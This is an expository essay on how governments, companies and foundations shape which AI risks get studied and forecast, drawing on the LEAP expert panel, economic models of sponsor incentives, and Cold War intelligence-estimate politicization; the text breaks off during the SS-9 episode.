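# How funders shape which AI risks get forecast and studied

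## What it means for a funder to shape a research agenda

Governments, AI companies and philanthropic foundations are the main funders of research into the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and of forecasts of how fast the technology will advance and how it will affect jobs, politics and security. They have their own reasons for wanting some questions answered and not others, so people who don't do the research partly decide what gets studied. Scholars have examined this kind of influence for decades in other fields, including medicine, nutrition and tobacco research, but their work on it in AI is more recent and less extensive.

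Roughly every month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for numerical forecasts about AI. The panel grew out of *Studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems built from LLMs*, a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.) The foundation wrote that experts disagreed about what such systems would be able to do within a few years, and that the right approach to policy and safety depended on the answer. It listed expert forecasts among the kinds of project it had in mind, and warned applicants that proposals would vary widely in how well they served its priorities. One of the resulting grants, $1,071,000 over two years, created the panel.

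*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the panel's first results, from 339 experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The researchers credit two funders, Open Philanthropy and an individual donor, Craig Falls. The questions came from academic papers, policy reports, prediction platforms, public writings by AI leaders, an advisory board and the panellists themselves, and neither funder is listed as a source. Open Philanthropy's influence came earlier, when it decided that a panel of this kind was worth having.

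Open Philanthropy described the purpose of the grant in two ways. *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes it as funding for forecasts of "AI capabilities, adoption, economic impacts, and other topics". A second notice of the same grant, *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, gives the subject as "potentially harmful AI capabilities". The broader description is closer to the panel's questions in its opening months, which included electricity use, driverless taxis and AI companionship. The foundation still filed the grant under AI risk.

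### Funders and their effects

A funder is whoever pays for a study or forecast: a government, a company, a foundation or an individual donor such as Falls.

An agenda effect is a funder's influence on which questions researchers ask. Coca-Cola is the familiar example. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review of research paid for by food companies, in which only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre belonging to Mars disclosed enough to analyse. Over 40 percent of the research concerned physical activity, which is a legitimate subject but draws attention away from sugary drinks as a cause of obesity. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* uses internal documents to describe a similar case in the sugar industry between 1959 and 1971. The industry paid for work on a vaccine against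 tooth decay and on enzymes that break up plaque, which diverted attention from the simpler remedy of eating less sugar.

A findings effect is a funder's influence on the answer researchers reach once they have taken up a question. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of drug and medical device studies, found that company-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results about 1.27 times as often as other studies. Companies may simply sponsor trials of products they already expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that anyone distorted a result.

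LEAP allows a small check for a findings effect. Many people who work on AI risk have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and its adherents might hold distinctive views about AI. They made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded. When Murphy and colleagues reduced the group's weight to match its share of the invitations, the overall forecasts did not change meaningfully. This is decent evidence that the group's overrepresentation did not skew the forecasts, but it doesn't test for an agenda effect, because reweighting the panel doesn't change the questions.

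A selection effect is influence that works by choosing whom to fund, without changing what any researcher believes. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) traces one through the history of drugs for irregular heartbeat. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A cautious group around Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth, counted irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Manufacturers gave their contracts to researchers who shared Morganroth's view, and these researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. One researcher lost his contracts after he began to find potentially deadly side effects. Morganroth held the same views before and after he received funding. In 1989, a large randomised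 trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of dying. Estimates of the deaths they caused run to tens or even hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner concede that ordinary conflicts of interest were also present, so the episode does not isolate the effect of selection. They add a formal model to show that selection alone would have been enough.

For much of the 1980s, whether those drugs kept patients alive was almost an under-demanded question. An under-demanded question is one whose answer would be worth more to the public than it costs, but no present funder gains enough from it to pay for a public answer. Patients had much to gain from a count of deaths, but the manufacturers already had a cheaper measure that favoured their products. At a conference the manufacturers convened, one speaker called measuring the prevention of cardiac death "unreasonably expensive".

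### Where a funder can act

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviews 68 publications on eight industries, from tobacco to gambling, and sorts the ways companies influence science into 19 strategies. Many of these concern lobbying and publicity. In the strategies that affect research itself, funders mainly exert control over the research question, the choice of researcher, the data and publication.

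Choosing the question is the most ordinary of these and is often done in the open, as in Open Philanthropy's call. It can also shift blame. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges" that discourage users from sharing undesirable material. Such work may be useful, but it treats users' behaviour, rather than the platform's design, as the problem.

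A funder that chooses the researchers has less need to dictate anything else. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, opened its data to academics for a study of the 2020 American election, the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The two academic leads already had ties to the company. They could pick their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design.

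A company that controls data can influence even researchers who take no money from it. Academics who joined Meta's earlier data-sharing scheme waited almost two years for the data. After they had produced several papers, the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate. X, formerly Twitter, told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Companies have also released far more data about what users do than about how the platforms' algorithms work, so outside research has concentrated on users, whether or not anyone planned it.

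Finally, a funder can influence what gets published. Scientists inside technology companies generally need approval to publish and work under non-disclosure agreements. In the best-known precedent, Exxon's researchers in the late 1970s forecast carbon emissions and global temperatures with remarkable accuracy, and the company chose not to disclose the findings. More recently, four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

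A company with a say in the analysis can also hold evidence of harm to a stricter statistical standard than evidence of benefit, without suppressing any results. Meta's internal researchers accepted a 10% false-positive threshold when measuring gains in well-being. The election study corrected for testing many outcomes at once, and after that correction a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform was not significant, though it would have been under the looser standard. Correcting for many tests is good practice, however, and the contrast is suggestive at most. Bak-Coleman and colleagues are arguing for stricter safeguards and draw most of their examples from social media. AI companies are in a similar position because they own the models that outsiders would need to examine, but it would take separate evidence to show whether they have used that position in the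 same way.

### The risks and the people who pay to study them

The phrase "AI risk" covers everything from deployment harms to catastrophic risk. Deployment harms appear once people and businesses are using a system, and they include hiring programs that discriminate, chatbots that manipulate their users, surveillance, and job losses. Catastrophic risk means very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI. It includes biological weapons developed with AI's help, attacks on vital infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe two loose communities that have formed around these two kinds of risk, usually called AI ethics and AI safety respectively. The communities share many concerns, including privacy and misinformation, and the line between them is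 blurred.

Harms from deployed AI systems leave victims, complaints and statistics that researchers can study. Campos and Schiff note that some catastrophic dangers may appear only in the future, so they cannot yet be studied directly. Researchers must rely on forecasts and laboratory experiments instead, which gives more influence to the people who decide which ones to fund.

Governments plausibly want security against attack and an economic lead over their rivals. Their funding can bring a national security perspective to the research, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for an institution that would monitor public sources for signs of AI escaping control.

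AI companies want products that are safe enough to sell, a good reputation and light regulation, so they have strong reasons to fund some kinds of safety research. Alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend, serves both the company and the public, because a system that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. Evidence of harm after release is less welcome to companies because it can lead to lawsuits and new rules. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that corporate research leans towards alignment and testing before release, and gives less attention to problems that appear later, such as bias.

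Philanthropies follow their founders' view of what matters. Campos and Schiff trace the organisations that study extreme AI risk to a few overlapping groups that had close relations with major donors: transhumanists, who look forward to a "post-human" future; an internet community devoted to better reasoning; and effective altruists. *Signals in the Noise* recommends that its proposed institution be funded mainly by philanthropy, because philanthropy can be independent of the AI companies. It also acknowledges that philanthropists are not accountable to voters and hold particular assumptions about the nature and timing of AI risk.

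These groups overlap. Peter Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on extinction from AI. The institute's founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and Thiel became its first investor. Funders with different motives can also choose the same subject. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) observes that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute, both mainly funded technical alignment. Perhaps alignment is important enough that any funder would choose it, or perhaps the company and the government took advice from the same people.

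### Why a question goes unanswered

A question about AI may have no studies or forecasts because no funder wants the answer, because the question is too hard or unimportant, or because studying it would cost too much for what researchers could learn. The gap in the literature looks the same in each case, which is the main difficulty in judging how far funders have shaped the field.

A shortage of research on how people use AI systems, and how that use affects them, could come from its cost as easily as from a funder's lack of interest. Such research costs more than running tests on a model, and *Studying People to Study AI* calls on funders to allow for the difference. LEAP's first three surveys, similarly, dwelt little on catastrophe. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's public announcement, Connacher Murphy explained that the institute tends to study risks in separate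 projects, with respondents who know the particular danger well, and that some risk questions would follow in later surveys. The gap therefore need not mean that the funder or the forecasters were avoiding the subject.

The explanations lead to different expectations. If a question lacks only money, studies should appear soon after a funder is willing to pay for them. If it is hard, funded studies will be inconclusive. If it is unimportant, its value of information (the expected gain from being able to decide differently once the answer is known) is low, and few people who face real decisions should be asking for the answer. In practice the causes overlap. A question can be hard because a company holds the data, which makes the company partly responsible for the difficulty. Funders also help decide what counts as important, since the researchers they support go on to edit journals and advise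 governments.

Some kinds of evidence separate these explanations better than others. Theory can show when a sponsor would gain from leaving a question alone, but not that any sponsor did so. Archives sometimes preserve a client's motives in the client's own words. Statistical comparisons of sponsored and independent studies are good at detecting effects on findings, but they can't be used on a neglected question because there are no studies to compare. Grant records list what funders funded and usually omit what they turned down, while publication counts miss work that a company kept to itself. Sets of forecasting questions show what somebody thought worth asking, but seldom why other questions were left out. A change of funder is the closest thing to an experiment, provided that little else changed at the same time.

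Surveys and interviews with researchers give conflicting answers about whether funders shape their agendas. Some studies of ties between universities and industry find that these ties skew academic agendas towards private needs, while others find no significant skew. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* attributes the conflict partly to method, because researchers may be unaware of outside influences on their choice of topic. A scientist quoted in *Alcohol industry involvement in science* was certain that the drinks industry pays for research on certain kinds of issue and avoids key policy questions, but the review classes this as an expressed view rather than an empirical finding. People inside a company or funding body can sometimes report a refusal or a deletion that no outsider could have seen, but they may know only about their own part of the organisation, and some are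 in a dispute with the employer they describe.

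## Theory: why a sponsor pays for some answers and not others

A study's value of information is the average gain from acting on its answer, with each possible answer weighted by how likely it is.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a product that may be dangerous. A study would cost $1m and has a 20% chance of finding a serious hazard. If it finds one and the result becomes public, customers and regulators can respond, and society gains $50m, net of the company's losses. The company saves $8m by avoiding accidents but loses $20m from lower sales and new rules. If the study finds nothing, nothing changes.

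For society, the study is worth 0.2 × $50m = $10m, ten times its cost. For the company, a public study is worth 0.2 × ($8m − $20m) = −$2.4m, so it would refuse even if somebody else paid. A private study is worth 0.2 × $8m = $1.6m to the company, because it can make whatever repairs save it money without losing sales. That exceeds the $1m cost, so the company pays for the study and keeps the result secret. Society gets some benefit from the repairs, but customers don't know to avoid the product and makers of similar products learn nothing from the study.

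The conflict gets worse as a hazard seems more likely. At a 50% chance, the public study is worth $25m to society and −$6m to the company.

Other changes to the figures can align the two interests or stop the research. In each case, the company compares a study's value with its $1m cost.

| Change to the example | Value to society | Value to company if public | Value to company if private | What the company does |
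|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10m | −$2.4m | $1.6m | Pays for a private study |
| Avoided accidents save it $30m, because the law makes it compensate victims | $10m | $2m | $6m | Would pay for a public study, but prefers a private one |
| It loses only $2m in sales and new rules | $10m | $1.2m | $1.6m | Would pay for a public study, but prefers a private one |
| Avoided accidents save it only $4m | $10m | −$3.2m | $0.8m | Pays for nothing |
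| The chance of a hazard is 10% | $5m | −$1.2m | $0.8m | Pays for nothing |

The company will pay for a public study only if its savings exceed its losses by more than $5m. It prefers secrecy unless publicity costs it nothing, as might happen with a fault that customers would notice anyway.

Companies do publish safety studies, and the example can explain this if a clean result also has value. If public reassurance is worth more than $4.25m to the company, an 80% chance of getting it is worth more than the $1m cost and the $2.4m expected loss combined. But the company does better by studying the product in private and publishing only a clean result. With reassurance worth $4.25m, that plan yields an expected profit of $4m, while a commitment to publish would break even. The plan depends on outsiders not knowing that the study took place, because they could otherwise infer a bad result when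 nothing was published.

### Who else might pay

It is hard for the public to fund the study directly because published knowledge is what economists call a public good, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily charge for it. If the $10m benefit falls evenly on five million customers, each gains $2, so none of them will spend $1m on the study, and each would rather let the others pay. This is the usual argument for having governments or foundations pay for such research, but they have gains and losses of their own. A ministry that has promoted the product, for example, may not welcome a study of its dangers. When no funder expects a net private gain from answering a question, that question is under-demanded.

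In *Undone Science*, the sociologists Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) described research that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored even though social movements or civil society groups often consider it worth pursuing. They argued that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and that research has become expensive, so knowledge tends to follow the interests of privileged groups. They called this only a tendency, because funders vary, elites disagree, scientists have some independence, and some projects need no outside money. In one of their four case studies, residents near industrial plants measured air pollution with their own equipment.

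Undone science and under-demanded questions overlap, but a group may call for a study that would cost more than its answer is worth, and a valuable question may have no group calling for it to be studied. For example, a marginal part of the British breast cancer movement saw research on environmental causes as undone science, while most of the movement accepted the priorities of established researchers.

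Research gaps also have causes other than lack of money. Frickel and colleagues describe a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes, where regulators assessed substances one at a time. Critics replied that there were tens or even hundreds of thousands of them, too many to test, so calls for more testing prolonged a policy that could not work. In separate interviews with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities, some had avoided topics for fear of activists or public hostility. Alcohol researchers, for instance, wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but considered the subject taboo.

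Gaps in research on a product's risks often exist alongside a much larger body of industry-funded work supporting its safety, according to *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*. A company that publishes only favorable results would help produce that pattern, but so would a product that is safe.

### Telling the boss what the boss believes

A funder who sincerely wants an answer can still get a distorted one. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this to the way employers reward effort they can't observe. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the basic model. A boss has a rough estimate of some quantity she needs to know. An employee can produce a better estimate, which becomes more accurate the harder he works. Nobody will ever learn the true figure, so the boss can't pay for accuracy and can only pay more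 the closer his estimate comes to hers.

Rewarding an employee when his estimate is close to his boss's is reasonable as long as he doesn't know what she thinks. Both estimates scatter around the truth, so his will be closer to hers, on average, if he works carefully. Once he can find out her opinion, however, he can earn the reward by moving his estimate towards it. He then puts effort into learning what she believes, which gives her no new information about the problem.

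In the worked example, suppose the company asks an analyst how likely a hazard is before deciding whether to pay for a study. The analyst's evidence points to 20%, but he knows his manager believes the figure is 5%, so he reports 10%. At 10% the private study is worth only $0.8m to the company, so it drops a study it would have wanted to carry out at 20%. This is a findings effect that harms the funder, among others.

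Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the urge to conform tends to concentrate decisions at the top. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can make the worker both exert effort and tell the truth. Prendergast's trade-off between incentive pay and honesty is therefore a risk of badly designed rewards, which a firm can avoid if it is able to write such a contract.

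Overcoming Bias objects instead that real bosses with yes-men usually make their views plain, whereas a boss in the model should hide her opinion until the last moment and keep her employees from comparing notes. The post suggests that real bosses do this because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. If so, a foundation's programme officer who must satisfy a board could face the same pressure as the forecaster they hire.

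The model applies best when the client finds out late, or never, whether an answer was right. A client can score a forecast of next month's sales and pay for accuracy. It can't check a forecast for 2050 before payment is due, nor a warning about a disaster that it then prevents.

### Funding people who already agree

Holman and Bruner modeled the selection effect they had traced in the history of the heart drugs by adapting philosopher Kevin Zollman's simulation. In it, researchers test whichever of two treatments they think is better, then revise their beliefs using their own and their colleagues' results.

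The model has 20 researchers. Giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time and giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time, so the drug does harm. Researchers measure success in different ways, and each method makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. They start out running different numbers of trials, between 50 and 100 a round. From time to time a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of someone already in the field. A researcher who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be copied.

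The company then funds anyone whose method shows the drug succeeding more than 48% of the time, and the money pays for extra trials in every round. These trials immediately give colleagues more favourable data, and they make the researcher more likely to train the next generation. Nobody changes a belief or a method because of the money. Even small amounts of funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts made it less likely still. The effect requires some variety of methods, because the company has nobody to favour if everyone measures success in the same way.

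Holman and Bruner also added a public agency that funds productive researchers, which made matters worse. The agency funded anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round, including trials the company had paid for. A researcher with 60 trials of her own and 20 from the company would qualify, while an independent colleague with 70 would not. The community did significantly better when the agency ignored company-funded trials. Many of the company-funded researchers in the real episode also held grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American public funder of medical research.

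The company in this model knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform, which no real funder does. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) removes that assumption. Its company learns by trial and error which of 100 scientists produce results it likes. It can still disrupt agreement on the truth, and where methods vary widely it can push the field to the opposite conclusion. It has to experiment to do so, making half its choices at random, and it fails if it commits to its early favourites.

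They also tested a funder that chose scientists at random. When it was the only funder, every scientist ended up believing the correct hypothesis. When the company was funding scientists too, the random funder still helped, but agreement took longer, and in some runs the scientists never agreed. They suggest further study of grant lotteries, which usually draw from proposals that have passed a quality check. They doubt that Holman and Bruner's remedy would be practical, because researchers disclose their ties so unreliably that an agency can't easily tell which work a company has paid for.

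### Passing on true results

A funder can also mislead the public without paying for any research. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet emphasising research that favoured cigarettes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the effects such a campaign can have when every result it shares is real.

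In this model, scientists again choose between two options. Option A is known to work half the time. Option B works slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Policymakers run no experiments and start out doubting B. They learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result and forwards only those that happen to make B look worse. The propagandist has no contact with the scientists, who eventually discover that B is better.

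The propagandist relies on results that are misleading by chance. Suppose that B works 55% of the time and that 20 scientists each test it ten times a round. About 26% of these experiments will produce more failures than successes, which gives the propagandist roughly five misleading results to forward. In this model, a policymaker's belief depends on the total number of successes minus the total number of failures. An average experiment adds one to that difference, and an average misleading result subtracts about three. If a policymaker listens to ten scientists, their results add ten each round and the propagandist's subtract about 16, so the policymaker becomes steadily more convinced of a falsehood. If the policymaker listens to all 20, their results add 20, which outweighs the 16, and the policymaker slowly learns the truth.

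Weatherall and colleagues express the same contest as an equation, B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t), where B(t) is a policymaker's current confidence in the better option. The scientists' factor, Y_S, is always above 1, and the propagandist's factor, Y_P, is always below 1. If their product is less than 1, confidence falls. A long scientific debate then harms the public, because it gives the propagandist more rounds to lower the policymaker's confidence.

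Part of the effect comes from repetition, since a policymaker may hear a misleading result twice, from the scientist who produced it and from the propagandist. If policymakers count each result only once, the one who listens to ten scientists gains ten and loses about eight, and so moves towards the truth. Weatherall and colleagues ran their simulations with and without counting repeats and found the same general pattern, though the propagandist had less influence when repeats didn't count. They defend counting repeats as realistic, because people give more weight to what they hear more often.

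Larger experiments protect policymakers better against a propagandist. About 13% of experiments with 100 tests point to the wrong conclusion, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of those with 1,000 tests, so the propagandist has almost no misleading results to send them. Adding scientists doesn't necessarily help, because policymakers with limited time still listen to the same number while the propagandist has more results to choose from. A public funder with a fixed budget should therefore prefer a few large studies to many small ones.

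The propagandist can also run experiments and publish only those that turn out badly for B. This works best when each experiment is as small as possible. A single study of 1,000 tests would almost certainly favour B, but 1,000 studies of one test each would produce about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish. Running experiments costs more than forwarding other people's results, and readers may discount the work because of who paid for it. Weatherall and colleagues think forwarding is often the better strategy for a company, especially when the field is large and the question is difficult.

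Forwarding also works well with selective funding, which increases the supply of convenient results. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose sound research established that asbestos causes lung cancer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call such funding "industrial distraction". In the worked example's terms, a public study of someone else's hazard does not reduce the funder's sales and may protect some.

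### What weakens these effects

Simulations can show that a mechanism could produce a given result. Weatherall and colleagues could simulate the same scientific community with and without the propagandist and compare the outcomes, which historians of tobacco can't do. They accept that this alone can't prove the industry's campaign delayed regulation, and they rely on historical work for the rest. Holman and Bruner likewise rely on their reading of the history to claim that selection was the main cause of the heart-drug disaster.

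The size of an effect is harder to get from a model, because it depends on numbers the modeller chose, such as how widely methods vary or how many scientists a policymaker consults. The same is true of the worked example, where changing one invented figure, the company's losses, from $20m to $2m made the company willing to pay for a public study. Measurements of these effects have to come from real research, and they are incomplete. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) describes the extent of company influence in its own field as poorly characterised.

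Competing funders can fill some of the gaps. If a rival expected to gain more than $5m from the company's lost sales, it would pay for the public study. This only works if the hazard is specific to one firm's product rather than shared by the whole industry. Patient groups can play a similar role. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* describes how patient associations won medical and political attention for rare diseases that mainstream research had long neglected.

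More competition among the people doing the work helps less reliably. Nyman and Cummins (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, modelled employees who compete for a prize and found that the contest can push them to agree too much with preconceived notions. A client who invites several contractors to bid may therefore get several proposals that repeat the client's own opinion.

Curiosity protects researchers' choice of questions from funders more than it protects their findings. A curious scientist may study a question that no funder likes if it is cheap enough to pursue without a grant. But every researcher in Holman and Bruner's simulation was already trying to find the truth, and the community still went wrong. Rules about method protect findings more directly. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the requirements for bringing a drug to market limit industry's influence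 by narrowing the range of methods. A young field without agreed tests would give a funder more methods to choose from.

Concern for reputation can push an expert either to agree with a funder or to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, point out that a person may defy a superior to show talent when he alone knows how good his information is. An expert who wants to look independent may therefore exaggerate a disagreement, which also distorts the advice, though not in the way a funder would want.

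A company's fear of exposure can discourage research as well as secrecy. Suppose a concealed hazard has a 10% chance of becoming public and costing the company $40m in damages and lost trust. The expected penalty of $4m halves the $8m saved by finding the hazard, so a private study is worth 0.2 × ($8m − $4m) = $0.8m, less than its $1m cost. The company no longer pays for it, and still has no reason to pay for a public one. The company would comply with a law requiring it to test the product and publish the result if the expected penalty for refusing exceeded $3.4m, the $1m cost of the study plus the $2.4m it expects to lose by publishing.

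## Archives: intelligence estimates and the policymakers who wanted them

The United States government has paid analysts to forecast foreign threats since the early Cold War. Historians can now read many of the analysts' drafts, along with cables and memos from the officials who used the forecasts. These papers sometimes record what a policymaker wanted a forecast to show, which modelers can only assume.

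The most authoritative of these forecasts is the National Intelligence Estimate. *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022), a history that draws on the archives, describes how a small Office of National Estimates wrote these estimates in the 1960s. The office's members were intelligence professionals, retired officers, diplomats and academics, and they reported to the Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The office chose topics after hearing from government departments, collected analysis from the civilian and military intelligence agencies, and combined it into a single text. It pushed for consensus, but an agency that still disagreed could put its dissent in a footnote. The main readers were the president, his national security staff, and the State and Defense departments. The government therefore both paid for the estimates and was their main reader,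 and it often had a policy that depended on their conclusions.

### Why leaders press for an answer

In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) defines politicization as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. It is direct when leaders use promises or threats to push for a particular conclusion, and indirect when they only make their wishes known. He also includes subversion, in which analysts slant an estimate to undermine a policy they dislike.

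Leaders can ignore an intelligence estimate, but Rovner argues that some risk a scandal to change one because they need it to persuade other people. He calls this the oversell model. Intelligence rests on secrets that critics can't check, and it persuades best without the doubts that analysts normally attach to it. He predicts that leaders will press for a supportive estimate when they have publicly committed to a policy and also face a domestic group, such as Congress or their own party, that is strong enough to damage the policy or their careers. They have little reason to do so if either condition is missing.

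The boss in Prendergast's model wanted the truth and got flattery by accident, whereas Rovner's leaders want support. But the two accounts overlap in indirect politicization, which Pillar, in *The Perils of Politicization*, considers much more common than the direct kind. Pillar, who spent 28 years at the CIA, argues that analysts rarely need to be told what policymakers would like to hear, because they can learn it from speeches and newspapers. Most judgements are matters of degree, so even a slight awareness of what would be welcome can shift them a little.

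Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, describes a difficulty that would remain even if nobody applied pressure. Analysts must address policymakers' concerns or their work is useless. According to Warner's *Politicization and Advantage* (2019), Betts approves of packaging an estimate to engage those concerns, so long as policy never determines the judgement itself. Working closely with policymakers helps analysts address their concerns, but it can also let policy influence the judgement. Sherman Kent, who led the Office of National Estimates in its early years, wanted analysts and policymakers kept apart. Pherson and Pherson object that analysts can then become too disengaged to help.

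In *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (2025), Betts points out that nearly every intelligence agency except the CIA belongs to a department with its own policies, such as Defense or State. CIA analysts could traditionally contradict those departments without harming their careers, but he thinks they have now lost that protection.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In response to concern in the White House and Congress, the CIA scheduled three major estimates for late 1959, according to a declassified CIA (1975) history. One of them, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (since published by the State Department), projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Within months, a joint Army, Navy, Air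 Force and CIA working group reported finding only one operational site, a test range.

By September 1961, new evidence had led to a sharp cut in the estimate. The agreed text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, rising to between 75 and 125 by mid-1963. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented. He believed there had been about 50 in mid-1961 and expected about 100 in mid-1962 and 250 in mid-1963. Some of his reasons were technical, but he also argued that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial force. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Soviet Union had deployed only four of its first-generation ICBMs in the field.

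The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles and bombers. Historians whom Rovner cites argue that it rewarded analysts whose estimates supported its case for that money, which would be a findings effect. The pressure did not come from President Dwight Eisenhower, who knew there was no missile gap but would not say so publicly for fear of exposing his sources. The Democrats used the issue against his party in the 1960 election. Self-interest can't explain the whole error, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and still stood behind the 1959 projection, which was also far too high.

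### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

By 1967 President Lyndon Johnson's administration was telling the public that it was winning a war of attrition in Vietnam. It said Communist forces would soon reach a "crossover point", after which they would lose fighters faster than they could replace them. That claim depended on the number of Communist fighters, which the American military command in Saigon put at just under 300,000. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, concluded from captured documents that the true figure might be twice as large, because the command had undercounted part-time village forces and other irregulars. He estimated that booby traps laid by irregulars caused a fifth of American casualties. The military replied that the village forces were largely women, children and old men, and should not be counted as soldiers.

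The first draft of a special estimate, in June 1967, followed the CIA and put the total at 460,000 to 570,000. In August the two sides nearly agreed on a version that listed the disputed groups separately.

| Group | Military command | CIA |
|---|---|---|
| North Vietnamese troops and full-time Vietcong fighters | 121,000 | 121,000 |
| Administrative services | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Guerrillas | 60,000 | 100,000 |
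| Part-time village defence forces | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Political cadres | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total | 431,000 | 491,000 |

The totals were only 60,000 apart, but both were far above the figure that reporters had been hearing. Senior officials in Washington and Saigon insisted on a single number. When the negotiators met again in September, George Carver of the CIA cabled home that the military was "stonewalling, obviously under orders" and would accept nothing above 300,000. A few days later he gave in. The final estimate in November put enemy strength at 223,000 to 248,000. It described the village forces and political cadres without giving their size but included their dead in the enemy's losses, which made the enemy look close to exhaustion.

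The military's motives are documented. In May two officers had briefed the American commander, General William Westmoreland, on studies that broadly supported the CIA. He asked, "What am I going to tell Congress?" General Creighton Abrams warned in a cable that including the village forces would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He noted that the press had been given a figure of about 299,000 and that "we have been projecting an image of success". He expected reporters to draw a gloomy and mistaken conclusion from the change. After the estimate came out, Westmoreland cited it as evidence that the enemy was short of men and said American troops might begin to leave within two years. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

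The CIA's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, concludes that its working-level analysts were right about enemy numbers. The political scientist James Wirtz thinks the CIA's methods were shoddy and its revised figure largely wrong, and he points out that the White House let the agency argue its case for months. Rovner answers that an administration interested only in accuracy would have accepted the split version in August. Rovner's reading seems better, because the dispute by then was mostly about which groups to include in the headline figure, so even if Wirtz is right about Adams's arithmetic, it would matter little.

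Johnson had treated unwelcome estimates very differently in 1964, when the Office of National Estimates challenged the "domino theory", the belief that the fall of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours. The White House ignored the estimate. Johnson had not yet committed to a definite policy, and he faced no organised opposition to the war. The contrast with 1967 fits the oversell model well, although much else about the war had also changed by then.

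The forecasts could still have been wrong without pressure. In March 1967 Carver privately told Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, that the insurgency would probably be visibly failing within about eighteen months. In December the CIA's Saigon station warned of something like Tet, and Carver passed the warning to the White House with a note casting doubt on its assumptions.

### The SS-9 and Team B

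In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, and had to persuade a reluctant Congress to fund it. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that a large Soviet missile, the SS-9, already carried or would soon carry MIRVs, which are warheads that a single missile can send to separate targets. The 1968 intelligence estimate had concluded that the SS-9 could not carry them, and Richard Helms, the Director of Central Intelligence, refused to reverse that judgement.

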